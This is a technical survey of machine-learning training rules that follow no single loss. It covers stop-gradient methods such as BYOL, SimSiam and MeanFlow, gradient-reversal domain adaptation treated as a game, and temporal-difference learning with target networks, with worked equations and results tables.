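Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, worked out how the outputs change during training in a linear network with random Gaussian inputs. Their program doesn't train the predictor. Following earlier work by Tian and colleagues, it computes a linear predictor from the correlations among the outputs. The predictor multiplies each principal direction of the outputs by a factor λ, which increases with the variance in that direction. For a squared-error loss, each direction then changes independently, at a rate proportional to its current size:

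| Version | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient and predictor | λ(1 − λ) | λ settles at 1 |
| No stop-gradient | −(1 − λ)² | outputs shrink to zero |
| No predictor | 0 | no learning |

At λ = 0.5, a direction grows at a rate of 0.25 with the stop-gradient and shrinks at the same rate without it. Training therefore strengthens weak directions and weakens strong ones, although the code contains no term for variance. Halvagal and colleagues call this implicit variance regularisation and connect it to VICReg, which regulates variance with an explicit term. The last row contains a zero because the equations average out the differences between views, which would otherwise shrink the outputs.

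In this idealised setting, a hidden loss does exist. Let w be the size of the outputs in one direction, and suppose λ equals the variance, w². Then w changes at the rate w³ − w⁵, which is exact descent on

w⁶/6 − w⁴/4.

This function is lowest at the useful solutions, w = 1 and w = −1, and has a local maximum between them at the collapsed state, w = 0. The printed loss, ½w²(1 − w²)², is zero at all three points, so its value doesn't distinguish the useful solutions from collapse.

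For the cosine loss, which BYOL and SimSiam normally use, the theory implies that the λ's become equal to one another instead of settling at 1, and that without the stop-gradient the largest direction grows without limit instead of shrinking.

Halvagal and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on real photographs. With the computed predictor, the variances behaved much as the theory predicted. Ordinary BYOL uses a nonlinear, learned predictor. It matched the theory well under the cosine loss, but its variances spread over a wide range under squared error.

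The theory also led to a practical improvement. The factor λ in λ(1 − λ) makes weak directions slow to learn, so Halvagal and colleagues designed IsoLoss to remove it:

½‖z₁ − sg(z₂ + z₁ − Pz₁)‖²,

where P is the predictor. This has the same value as the ordinary loss, ½‖Pz₁ − sg(z₂)‖², but its growth rate is 1 − λ. They made a similar version for the cosine loss and tested it on CIFAR-10 without a moving-average target. The computed predictor reached 91.5% with IsoLoss, whereas runs with the ordinary gradient broke down at 12.1%. This is good evidence that the equations capture something real about larger networks, even if the exact hidden loss exists only in the linear model.

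### Other candidates

*The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (Jha, Blaschko and colleagues, 2024) argues that BYOL, SimSiam and several contrastive methods implicitly optimise a similar objective. This objective keeps the mean output over all images small and makes the average output for each image large. The account resembles that of Zhang and colleagues, but its derivations are loose. For SimSiam, the paper assumes that the predictor has almost perfectly learned the previous step's targets and barely responds to small changes in its input. For BYOL, the formula leaves out the predictor, although BYOL collapses without one.

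*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) interprets Chen and He's alternation as raising the mutual information between the two views' outputs, which is how much one reveals about the other. In one step, the online encoder moves towards the target. In the next, the target takes on the new weights, all at once in SimSiam and gradually in BYOL. The paper uses a standard bound on mutual information, whose second term compares outputs from unrelated images. The code for BYOL and SimSiam has no such term, but the paper proposes that their updates approximate it implicitly.

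Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, dispute the importance of mutual information. Any reversible scrambling of the outputs leaves it unchanged, so it can't by itself favour useful features. Their objective adds two quantities: how probable the pair of outputs is under an assumed model, and the entropy of the outputs, which measures how spread out they are. Collapse scores badly because it destroys the entropy. They argue that a predictor combined with a stop-gradient implicitly estimates the entropy that remains in one view's output when the other's is known. They classify BYOL and SimSiam as methods that don't add mutual information to this objective, whereas the 2025 paper treats raising mutual information as the purpose of the same updates.

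## Gradient reversal as a game between two objectives

Researchers looking for BYOL's hidden objective assume that its updates should minimise something. For gradient reversal, the designers specified what each part of the network should minimise. The domain classifier's loss appears in two of these objectives with opposite signs. On this view, the updates don't follow the gradient of any single scalar because training is a game, which should end at an equilibrium instead of a minimum.

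### Three parts and three updates

A classifier trained on one kind of data often fails on another. Domain adaptation tries to carry it over from a labelled source domain, such as computer-drawn digits, to an unlabelled target domain, such as photographs of house numbers. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) proposed learning features that look the same in both domains, hoping that a label classifier that works on one would work on the other.

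Their network has three parts. A feature extractor with parameters θ_f turns each image into a vector. From this vector, a label classifier (θ_y) predicts the digit, and a domain classifier (θ_d) predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. Let L_y be the label loss on source images, L_d the domain classifier's loss on all images, and μ the learning rate:

| Part | Its own loss | Update |
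|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | L_y − λL_d | θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f) |
| Label classifier | L_y | θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y |
| Domain classifier | L_d | θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d |

The positive number λ sets how strongly the features work against the domain classifier. A program that differentiates L_y + L_d produces the last two updates but gets the sign of λ wrong in the first. The gradient reversal layer fixes this. It sits between the features and the domain classifier and multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back. Ganin and Lempitsky call the whole objective a "pseudo-function", the same name that they give the layer. (The extended 2015 paper puts a second minus sign in front of the domain loss in this formula. Taken literally, that would train the domain classifier to fail and the features to help it, although the paper's separate list of updates is correct.)

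The printed total, L_y + L_d, is lowest when the domains are easy to tell apart, which is the opposite of the goal. If half the images come from each domain, a domain classifier that can only guess has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so L_d stays high in a successful run.

In *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022), Acuna, Law and colleagues treat the three parts as three players and prove that their updates have no potential. The cross-derivatives between θ_f and θ_d have opposite signs, as in the reversed product ab, so no choice of positive learning rates can make them equal. The game is only partly adversarial. The features and the label classifier both follow the ordinary gradient of the label loss, and the players oppose each other only on the domain loss.

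If the domain classifier were always optimal, a single loss would be enough to describe the training. By the envelope argument that Grill and colleagues applied to BYOL's predictor, the feature extractor and label predictor would then descend on L_y − λ·min L_d. For the usual classification loss, min L_d equals log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of features, which is zero when the distributions coincide and log 2 when they don't overlap. The network would therefore minimise the label loss plus λ times this divergence. In practice, the domain classifier doesn't stay optimal, because it takes one small step at a time while the features keep changing.

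### The link to generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, use the same measure of difference. A generator produces artificial images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to raise the discriminator's error. The real images in a GAN stay fixed while the generator's output changes, whereas domain-adversarial training changes both distributions because both pass through the same feature extractor. If the extractor produced the same feature vector for every input, the domain classifier could do no better than chance. Only the label loss keeps the features informative.

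Ganin and Lempitsky show that the reversal layer is a special case of giving the features and the domain classifier separate losses. They also tried an alternative from GANs, training the features on L_d with the domain labels swapped. This gives the features a larger gradient when the domain classifier is nearly certain of the right answer. Suppose it gives a source image a 1% probability of coming from the target domain. The gradient pushing the classifier's logit towards the wrong answer then has magnitude 0.01 with the reversal layer at λ = 1, and 0.99 with swapped labels. Swapping produced no significant improvement in their experiments.

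### The schedule and the early results

The domain classifier starts with random weights, so its first gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually:

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 at the halfway point. The 2015 paper adds that the schedule applied only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trained at full strength throughout, so it could learn to separate the domains before the features began to work against it.

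In the 2015 experiments, Ganin and colleagues compared their method with a network trained only on the source and with one trained on the target's true labels, which adaptation doesn't get to see. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M the same digits blended with colour photographs, and SVHN photographs of house numbers:

| Source and target | Source only | Gradient reversal | Trained on target |
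|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |

The method closed between two fifths and four fifths of the gap. It failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25% with or without it. The networks were small by later standards, but the results showed that a deliberately wrong backward rule could improve accuracy on unlabelled data.

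### Does training reach the saddle point?

The equilibrium is a saddle point of L_y − λL_d. At that point, no small change to the features and label classifier can lower this quantity, and no small change to the domain classifier can raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that stochastic gradient descent with the reversal layer "converges to a saddle point". The updates do stop at such a point, but that doesn't guarantee they will reach it.

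The reversed product is a counterexample, because its only equilibrium is a = b = 0 and in continuous time the pair circles that point forever. A step of size η changes (a, b) to (a + ηb, b − ηa), which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so no positive step size makes the pair converge. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or 37% per turn, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times its starting value. With η = 0.01, each turn takes ten times as many steps and increases the distance by 3%.

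Adding damping, in the form of a small penalty on each player's distance from zero, changes the update field to (b − ca, −a − cb) and makes the pair spiral inwards in continuous time. With c = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step, but with η = 0.3 it grows by 1.5%, because the error from taking finite steps outweighs the damping. Real networks may get damping from weight decay, or from a domain classifier whose loss has a clear minimum for the current features.

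Acuna and colleagues derive the general condition. If the players near an equilibrium approach it at rate s and rotate around it at a faster speed r, the learning rate has to stay below roughly

2s/(r² − s²).

Fast rotation with weak damping therefore requires very small steps. In one of their examples, s is 3 and r is about 99, which gives a step-size limit of about 0.0006, though the paper prints a value ten times as large. Ordinary descent on a loss has no rotation, so this limit is specific to games. Earlier experiments found strong rotation near the resting points of GANs, and Acuna and colleagues assume the same for domain-adversarial training because its adversarial part has the same form.

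### Other ways of taking a step

Several optimisers try to reduce the error from finite steps. Extragradient takes a trial step, computes the update there, and applies that update from the original point. The second-order Runge–Kutta method, which Acuna and colleagues recommend, averages the updates at the original and trial points. Consensus optimisation adds a term that shrinks the update field itself, and on the reversed product this term is exactly the damping described above. A program can also let the players move in turn, so that b responds to the new value of a. With η = 0.1, these methods have the following effects on the reversed product:

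| Method | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | +0.5% |
| Players move in turn | none in the long run |
| Simultaneous steps with damping 0.1 | −0.5% |
| Extragradient | −0.5% |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | +0.001% |

Extragradient looks better than Runge–Kutta here, but the Runge–Kutta methods did best when Acuna and colleagues adapted a digit classifier from MNIST to USPS, a set of digits from postal mail. Consensus optimisation came second, slightly ahead of plain gradient descent. Extragradient did worst and couldn't train with learning rates above 0.006.

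The difference may arise because a network also has directions in which the players approach the equilibrium without rotating. In these directions, extragradient is stable only up to half the maximum learning rate of gradient descent. Runge–Kutta follows the continuous path more closely in every direction, but it adds no damping. Acuna and colleagues prove that the learning-rate limit disappears to first order in the step size. The small positive number in the table is a higher-order error that their approximation leaves out.

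They also tested the second-order method on VisDA, a benchmark for adapting from rendered 3D models to photographs. With the original domain-adversarial network, it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, though with a larger batch and a higher learning rate. With a more recent domain-adversarial method, where they changed only the optimiser and its learning rate, accuracy rose from 72.9% after 29,500 steps to 76.4% after 10,500. Each Runge–Kutta step computes two gradients, but the total was still lower, at 21,000 gradient computations compared with 29,500.

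These gains fit the game account, which predicts that following the update field more accurately allows larger steps. But the learning rate changed along with the optimiser, as did the batch size in the first comparison, so the results don't isolate the effect of accuracy. They also don't show that the networks reached an equilibrium. The theory assumes that training starts near a suitable equilibrium and uses all the data at every step, and Acuna and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may fail and is hard to check.

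It also matters who counts as a player. Suppose the label classifier x and the features y share the cost

½(x² + 4xy + y²).

At x = y = 0, neither player can lower the cost alone, so the point is an equilibrium when they act separately. If they move together to x = −1 and y = 1, the cost falls from 0 to −1. Acuna and colleagues use a similar example to show that a three-player game can have an equilibrium that disappears when two of the players act as one. Gradient training moves x and y at once and would drift away from x = y = 0, and the stricter condition in their convergence analysis excludes this point.

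### One reversed step or several alternating steps

A gradient reversal layer allows all the players to be updated in a single backward pass. Many adversarial methods instead freeze one player while the other learns. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried both approaches in a game with two label classifiers and no domain classifier.

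Their alternating version repeats three steps. It first trains the whole network on labelled source images. It then freezes the features and trains the two classifiers to disagree about target images while still classifying source images correctly. Finally, it freezes the classifiers and trains the features to reduce the disagreement, repeating this step two to four times per batch. Target images on which the classifiers disagree tend to lie far from the source data, so the third step trains the features to move them closer.

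With a reversal layer, the classifiers raise the disagreement and the features lower it in the same backward pass. Saito and colleagues compared the versions on labelling every pixel of a street scene, going from computer-generated images to photographs of real cities. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent:

| Source and network | No adaptation | Alternating steps | Gradient reversal |
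|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, DRN-105 | 22.2 | 38.1–39.7 | 39.9 |
| GTA5, VGG-16 | 24.9 | 27.3–28.8 | 27.3 |
| Synthia, DRN-105 | 23.4 | 36.3–37.3 | 34.8 |

GTA5 images come from a video game, and Synthia is another synthetic dataset. The ranges cover the different numbers of repetitions. Reversal roughly matched the alternating steps on GTA5 and did somewhat worse on Synthia, but it trained faster and removed the need to choose the number of repetitions. The alternating version is the same game with only ordinary losses, used one at a time, so these results give no evidence that the incompatible equations themselves do any harm.

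### An equilibrium can have the wrong features

Even perfect convergence would not guarantee good results on the target domain. The method draws on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds the target error by the sum of three terms: the source error, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. The game reduces the first two terms on the assumption that the third is small and constant, but the third can grow when the features change.

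*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input number, x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. The rule "1 if x lies between −½ and 3/2" is correct in both domains. If the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At each point, any label classifier using these features is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

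Reflecting the target range, by mapping x to 2 − x, would also align the domains perfectly and give zero target error. The two feature maps give every player exactly the same losses, so both are equally good equilibria. Choosing the useful one requires target labels or an assumption about how the domains correspond.

The damage from alignment is more predictable when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that features with identical distributions force the classifier to predict each class at the same rate in both domains. If half of the source examples but 90% of the target examples belong to class 1, the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment and gives only about 7% here. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also describes a case in which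 aligned features do worse than random guessing on the target, although plain training on the source would have generalised. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that discarding information to align the domains can introduce an error that can't be observed, because the target has no labels.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the original network with gradient reversal on pairs of digit datasets whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to overtraining the features and the domain classifier. But Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar, slight fall on photographs of office objects, and it was much larger when they switched off the domain classifier. Some of the decline may therefore be ordinary overfitting to the source. Zhao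 and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared their results with a fixed accuracy level for the unadapted network.

Another result from 2015 weakens the link between alignment and accuracy. On product reviews, features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw text did, yet improved accuracy on the target domain. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. Adding gradient reversal to these features made the domains harder to tell apart and improved accuracy in most of the 12 domain pairings.

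### Attributes that survive the adversary

Researchers also use gradient reversal to remove sensitive information, such as a writer's race or gender, from a network's features. The adversary then predicts the attribute instead of the domain. Even when the adversary can only guess, the features may still contain the information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. They trained text encoders to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, using a reversal layer and an adversary that predicted one demographic attribute, such as race. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the attribute from its features. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50%. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0% after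 50 passes through the data, but an attacker with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. It reached 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training.

The other combinations gave similar results. In every row, the adversary itself ended near 50%:

| Main task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
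| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Reversal removed some of the information, but for gender and age it removed very little. (The race labels came from an automatic method based on location and dialect, which makes them unusually easy to predict from text.)

The reversed product suggests how an adversary can fail while the information remains. Let a be how strongly a feature reveals the attribute and b the weight that the adversary gives it. The adversary's success depends on ab, which is zero when b is zero. On the circular path, a is largest at exactly that point, so a new adversary would find the attribute immediately. If this were the whole explanation, restarting the adversary during training should help, but Elazar and Goldberg tried that and saw no improvement over their other methods. Larger adversaries, several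 adversaries at once and a larger λ each reduced the leakage somewhat, but none eliminated it. With λ above 5, training on the main task became extremely unstable.

An adversary's loss measures only how well that adversary does against the current features. The intended equilibrium requires that no adversary could do better, but training a single adversary in small steps does not test whether this is true.

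## Stop-gradient training as a search for a fixed point

In a game, the parameters stop changing only where every player's update is zero. For any update, even one that doesn't come from players with losses, we can ask where it is zero and whether training gets there. On this view, stop-gradient training searches for a fixed point, meaning parameter values that the update leaves unchanged. The idea is old in reinforcement learning.

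### Temporal-difference learning

Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate the value of each state of the environment, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state therefore equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which dates from 1988, turns the equation into a regression. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r, the loss is

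½(V(s) − sg(r + γV(s′)))².

The target contains the program's own estimate V(s′), so the update is a semi-gradient.

Suppose there is only one state, which always leads back to itself with reward r. The semi-gradient is V − (r + γV), so the update stops at V = r/(1 − γ). This is the correct value, because the discounted rewards r + γr + γ²r + … add up to it. A descent step of size 1 replaces V by

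V − (V − (r + γV)) = r + γV.

The map from V to r + γV is the Bellman operator, so a step of size 1 applies it once. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the fixed point is 10. Starting from 0, the estimate goes to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and each step removes 10% of the remaining distance. Smaller steps approach the same point more slowly.

With two states, the update can lose its potential and still find the right answer. Let A lead to B without a reward, and let B end the episode with a reward of 1. If both states come up equally often, V_A and V_B move at rates proportional to 0.9V_B − V_A and 1 − V_B. The cross-derivatives are 0.9 and 0, so the update field fails the symmetry test. But V_B settles at 1 whatever V_A does, and V_A then settles at 0.9. (Without the stop-gradient, the program would descend on the squared Bellman error, and errors at A would also move V_B.)

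The same thing happens with any number of states if the program stores a separate value for each. Applying the Bellman operator to two sets of values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Applying it repeatedly therefore leads from any starting values to the same fixed point, the true value function.

### When states share parameters

Most problems have too many states for a table, so programs compute values from features of the state. In the linear case, the value is a weighted sum of the features. Applying the Bellman operator may then produce a function that the features cannot represent, so a regression finds the closest one that they can, a step called projection. If applying the Bellman operator and then projecting gives back the same weights, those weights are a projected fixed point.

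*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) summarises the main guarantee. In a finite environment whose states keep recurring, linear TD learning converges to the unique projected fixed point, under standard conditions on the features and step sizes. The error at that point is at most a constant times the smallest error the features allow, where the constant depends on the discount. The guarantee requires on-policy data, meaning that states appear in the training data as often as they do under the behaviour that the program is evaluating.

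A small example shows what off-policy data can do. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so the correct values are 0. The program has a single weight w and estimates the two states' values as w and 2w. With γ = 0.9, the target at state 1 is 1.8w, which is 0.8w above the estimate, so an update there pushes w away from 0 at a rate of 0.8w. At state 2, the target is 0.2w below the estimate and the estimate has slope 2 in w, so an update pulls w towards 0 at a rate of 0.4w.

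An agent in this environment spends all but its first step in state 2, so on-policy training converges. If the data contain both states equally often, the average update is +0.2w and the weight grows without limit. Training then moves the weight away from the correct answer, even though that answer is still a fixed point and the program can represent it exactly.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a general criterion based on J, the update field's matrix of partial derivatives. If vᵀJv is negative for every nonzero vector v, a sufficiently small average step always brings the parameters closer to the fixed point. In the example, J is the single number −0.4 on-policy and +0.2 with the equal mixture.

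They split vᵀJv into two parts. One depends on the data and can turn positive when the next states respond more strongly to the parameters than the sampled states do, as state 2 does here. The other is the prediction error times the curvature of the value network. It is zero for linear functions, but in a neural network it can be large and positive, so TD learning can diverge even on-policy.

*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) attributes the instability of Q-learning to the "deadly triad" of function approximation, targets built from the program's own estimates, and off-policy data. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and its target uses the best next action:

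r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′.

Its data are off-policy by design, because the program learns about the best actions while the agent also tries others.

### What a target network changes

DQN, which learned to play Atari games at a human level in 2015, made Q-learning stable enough for neural networks partly by using a target network, a copy of the network being trained that supplies the targets and that DQN refreshes every K steps. Between refreshes the targets come from a fixed network, so training is ordinary regression on a real loss.

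The target network doesn't change the fixed points, since the update is zero only when the network matches its own targets. But it can change whether training reaches them. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) treat the K steps between copies as a single update of the target network in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. With K = 1, this is TD learning. With a very large K, the update fully refits the network to the current targets, which amounts to applying the Bellman operator and then the projection.

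In the example with one weight and equal data, a full refit multiplies w by 1.08, so the target network doesn't help. Adding a second weight u makes the values w and 2w + u, so the program can represent any pair of values. Plain TD learning still diverges, but a full refit now reproduces the Bellman operator exactly and shrinks the value of state 2 by 10% each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on exact averages diverges if the program refreshes the copy every nine steps or fewer, and converges if it waits ten or more.

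*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) reports that semi-gradient Q-learning diverged on a well-known counterexample by Baird. The version with a target network converged, because the features could represent every value function. The paper then constructs a problem where the features can't represent every value function and a target network alone fails.

The number of steps needed between refreshes, K, also depends on the learning rate. At 0.01, the two-weight example needs about 90. If the learning rate keeps falling while K stays the same, K eventually becomes too small. This agrees with the analysis by Fellows and colleagues, in which target networks can produce convergence when step sizes don't shrink to zero, but don't improve eventual convergence when they do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit for a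 related method, in which target networks stabilise training but don't change where it converges.

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, March 2026) still calls target networks the "de facto standard" for methods that learn values. Some programs copy the network at intervals, as DQN does, and others use a moving average, as BYOL does. Either way, the targets are out of date. Pleiss and colleagues tracked DQN on four small games and found that, in about 98% of snapshots, the current network was closer to the next target than the existing target was. Their method draws extra training examples and keeps those on which the old and current targets agree best. It raised the median peak score on a ten-game Atari benchmark by 38% and added less than 4% to the running time.

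Other work tries to remove the copy or shrink it. Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges without a target network if the value network has layer normalisation, which rescales its activations, and a penalty on large weights. Their method, PQN, also converged on Baird's counterexample, where versions without this regularisation failed. It was competitive on Atari games with Rainbow, an elaborate successor to DQN, and ran up to 50 times faster than DQN. In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (2025), Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues copy only the last layer and share the rest with the current network. This narrowed the performance gap and avoided most of the extra memory that a full copy needs.

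The theory was still incomplete in 2026, even for linear Q-learning. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) analyses both kinds of target update. The best next action can change as the weights change, so the update switches among a finite set of matrices. The paper certifies convergence by bounding how fast products of these matrices can grow.

### The stopgrad regression principle

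Shen and colleagues generalise the link between stop-gradient regression and fixed points beyond reinforcement learning. Let f be the function that the program is learning, x its input and y a random label. Their template is

L[f] = ½E‖f(x) − sg(T[f, y](x))‖²,

where the target operator T may use f in any way, including its derivatives, but has to be affine in the label:

T[f, y](x) = P[f](x) + Q[f](x)y + R(x)y.

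P and Q may depend on f, but R may not. The learned function appears exactly once outside the stop-gradient. In TD learning, x is the current state and y consists of the reward and the next state. If we write the next state as a probability distribution concentrated on one point, V(s′) is linear in y, so the template applies. It applies to Q-learning for the same reason.

The theorem states that f is stationary, meaning that its semi-gradient is zero, if and only if

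f(x) = T[f, E[y | x]](x)

for every input x that the training distribution covers. The stationary points are therefore exactly the fixed points of the target operator, with the label replaced by its average for each input. The proof assumes that the functions involved are continuous and the loss is finite.

To prove it, add a small change εh to f. The stop-gradient keeps the target constant, so the loss changes at the rate

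E[(f(x) − T[f, y](x)) · h(x)].

Because T is affine in y, averaging it over the labels for a given x gives its value at the average label. This leaves E[g(x) · h(x)], where g(x) = f(x) − T[f, E[y | x]](x) is the semi-gradient. This expression can be zero for every h only if g is zero everywhere, because if g were nonzero at some point, a change h concentrated near that point and aligned with g would make it positive.

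Without the affine condition, the average target can differ from the target at the average label. For example, if y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is y², the average target is 1, but the target at the average label is 0.

A unit step along −g replaces f with T[f, E[y | x]], just as the unit step in the one-state example applied the Bellman operator. The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeating this step converges or that the fixed point is unique. For TD learning and Q-learning, convergence and uniqueness follow from the older result that their Bellman operators shrink the difference between any two value functions.

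Shen and colleagues add a condition for uniqueness by splitting the loss into two parts:

L[f] = ½E‖g(x)‖² + V[f].

Here V[f] is half the variance that remains in the targets once x is known. If Q doesn't depend on f, a condition called additive label noise, this variance is a constant V. The loss can't go below V, and it equals V at the stationary points and nowhere else. If just one function reaches V, it is the only stationary point. In these cases the printed loss measures the distance from a solution, although training doesn't follow its gradient.

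TD learning doesn't meet the condition. If a state leads to B or C at random, the variance of its target depends on how much the estimates for B and C differ. Making those estimates equal lowers this part of the loss even when the true values differ, so a lower printed loss doesn't necessarily mean a better value function.

### Flow maps and MeanFlow

Many image generators gradually turn random noise into a picture. To train one, a program draws a noise image x₀ and a real image x₁ and mixes them as x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. The mixture moves with velocity x₁ − x₀. In a method called flow matching, a network learns by ordinary regression the average velocity v(t, x) of all mixtures that pass through the point x at time t. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and follows v from t = 0 to t = 1, usually in many small steps, running the network at each one.

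A flow map F(t, u, x) gives the place that a point at x at time t will reach by time u, so a network that learns it can jump the whole way at once. Programs usually write it as

F(t, u, x) = x + (u − t) f(t, u, x),

where f is the average velocity over the journey. As a point travels along its path, its destination at time u stays the same. Hence ∂F/∂t + (∂F/∂x)v = 0, and substituting the formula for F gives

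f = v + (u − t)(∂f/∂t + (∂f/∂x)v).

MeanFlow, which Geng and colleagues introduced in 2025, regresses f on the right-hand side of this equation. Since v is unknown, it replaces v with the sample velocity x₁ − x₀, and it puts the derivatives of f inside a stop-gradient. The target is affine in the sample velocity, whose average at a given point is v, so by the theorem f is stationary exactly when it satisfies the equation. Only the true flow map satisfies it, because the equation keeps the predicted destination constant along any true path, and at the end of the path the prediction equals the actual position.

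### Removing the stop-gradient from MeanFlow

The same argument shows what goes wrong without the stop-gradient. The sample velocity is v + ξ, where ξ is noise with average zero. The prediction error is then g − (∂F/∂x)ξ, so the loss contains the average of ‖(∂F/∂x)ξ‖². The stop-gradient removes this term's gradient. The full gradient reduces the term by shrinking ∂F/∂x, which moves the destinations of different starting points closer together.

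*Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) computes the effect for one-dimensional data. The data followed a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the model could represent the correct flow map exactly. With the stop-gradient, the update is not the gradient of any function, yet it converged on the correct values. Without the stop-gradient, the update is the true gradient of the loss as written, and it led to a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.41.

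Shen and colleagues stress that the simplified loss is at fault, not full gradients. The full gradient would be sound if the loss used v instead of the sample velocity. Improved MeanFlow, a later version, replaces the sample velocity in the derivative term with the network's estimate of v. This makes the label noise additive and restores the true flow map as the unique stationary point.

Goldstein and colleagues' method, SGFlow, subtracts an estimate of the noise term from the loss. Its update has no potential either, but is stationary only at the true flow map. On CIFAR-10, SGFlow produced the best images of the four methods they compared with 10 steps each, though no method was best at every number of steps.

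### Convergence without a potential

Shen and colleagues show that MeanFlow's update has no potential by applying the symmetry test to functions instead of parameters. They start from f = 0 and consider two small changes, t² and t. The effect of the first change on the update, measured along the second, differs from the effect of the second measured along the first. The difference is the average of (u − t)t², which is positive, so the update fails the test.

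The update still converges in their setting, and they found an exact formula for the path. If F₀ is the untrained map and F* the true one, the map after training time τ is

F_τ(t, u, x) = F₀(s, u, F*(t, s, x)), with s = u − e^(−τ)(u − t).

The learned map follows the true flow from t to a hand-off time s and uses the untrained map for the rest. The hand-off comes 63% of the way through at τ = 1 and 95% at τ = 3. If certain derivatives are bounded, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−τ). Simulations on a grid matched the formula almost perfectly, but they used no neural network.

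The result holds for MeanFlow from the start of training, but the proof for improved MeanFlow and two other methods assumes that the network has already learned the exact velocity v through flow matching.

### New placements that save memory

The two further methods come from earlier work by Boffi and colleagues. Eulerian self-distillation (ESD) penalises violations of the equation for ∂F/∂t. Lagrangian self-distillation (LSD) uses the fact that the destination moves with the local velocity as u increases. Both take the velocity from the network and train that estimate by flow matching.

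Earlier versions of these methods left a derivative of f outside the stop-gradient, so the theorem didn't apply and the program had to differentiate a derivative. Shen and colleagues moved the derivative inside and called the resulting losses "slim" ESD and LSD. Other researchers proposed equivalent losses at about the same time. With the flow-matching term included, the true flow map is the only stationary point of each loss.

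They trained each version on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds. Image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better:

| Method | Stop-gradient | Peak memory (GiB) | FID, 1 step | FID, 10 steps | FID, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | none | 64.6 | 34.3 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| ESD | earlier | 50.0 | 122.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 |
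| ESD | slim | 31.2 | 25.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| LSD | none | 60.8 | 291.9 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| LSD | earlier | 41.0 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
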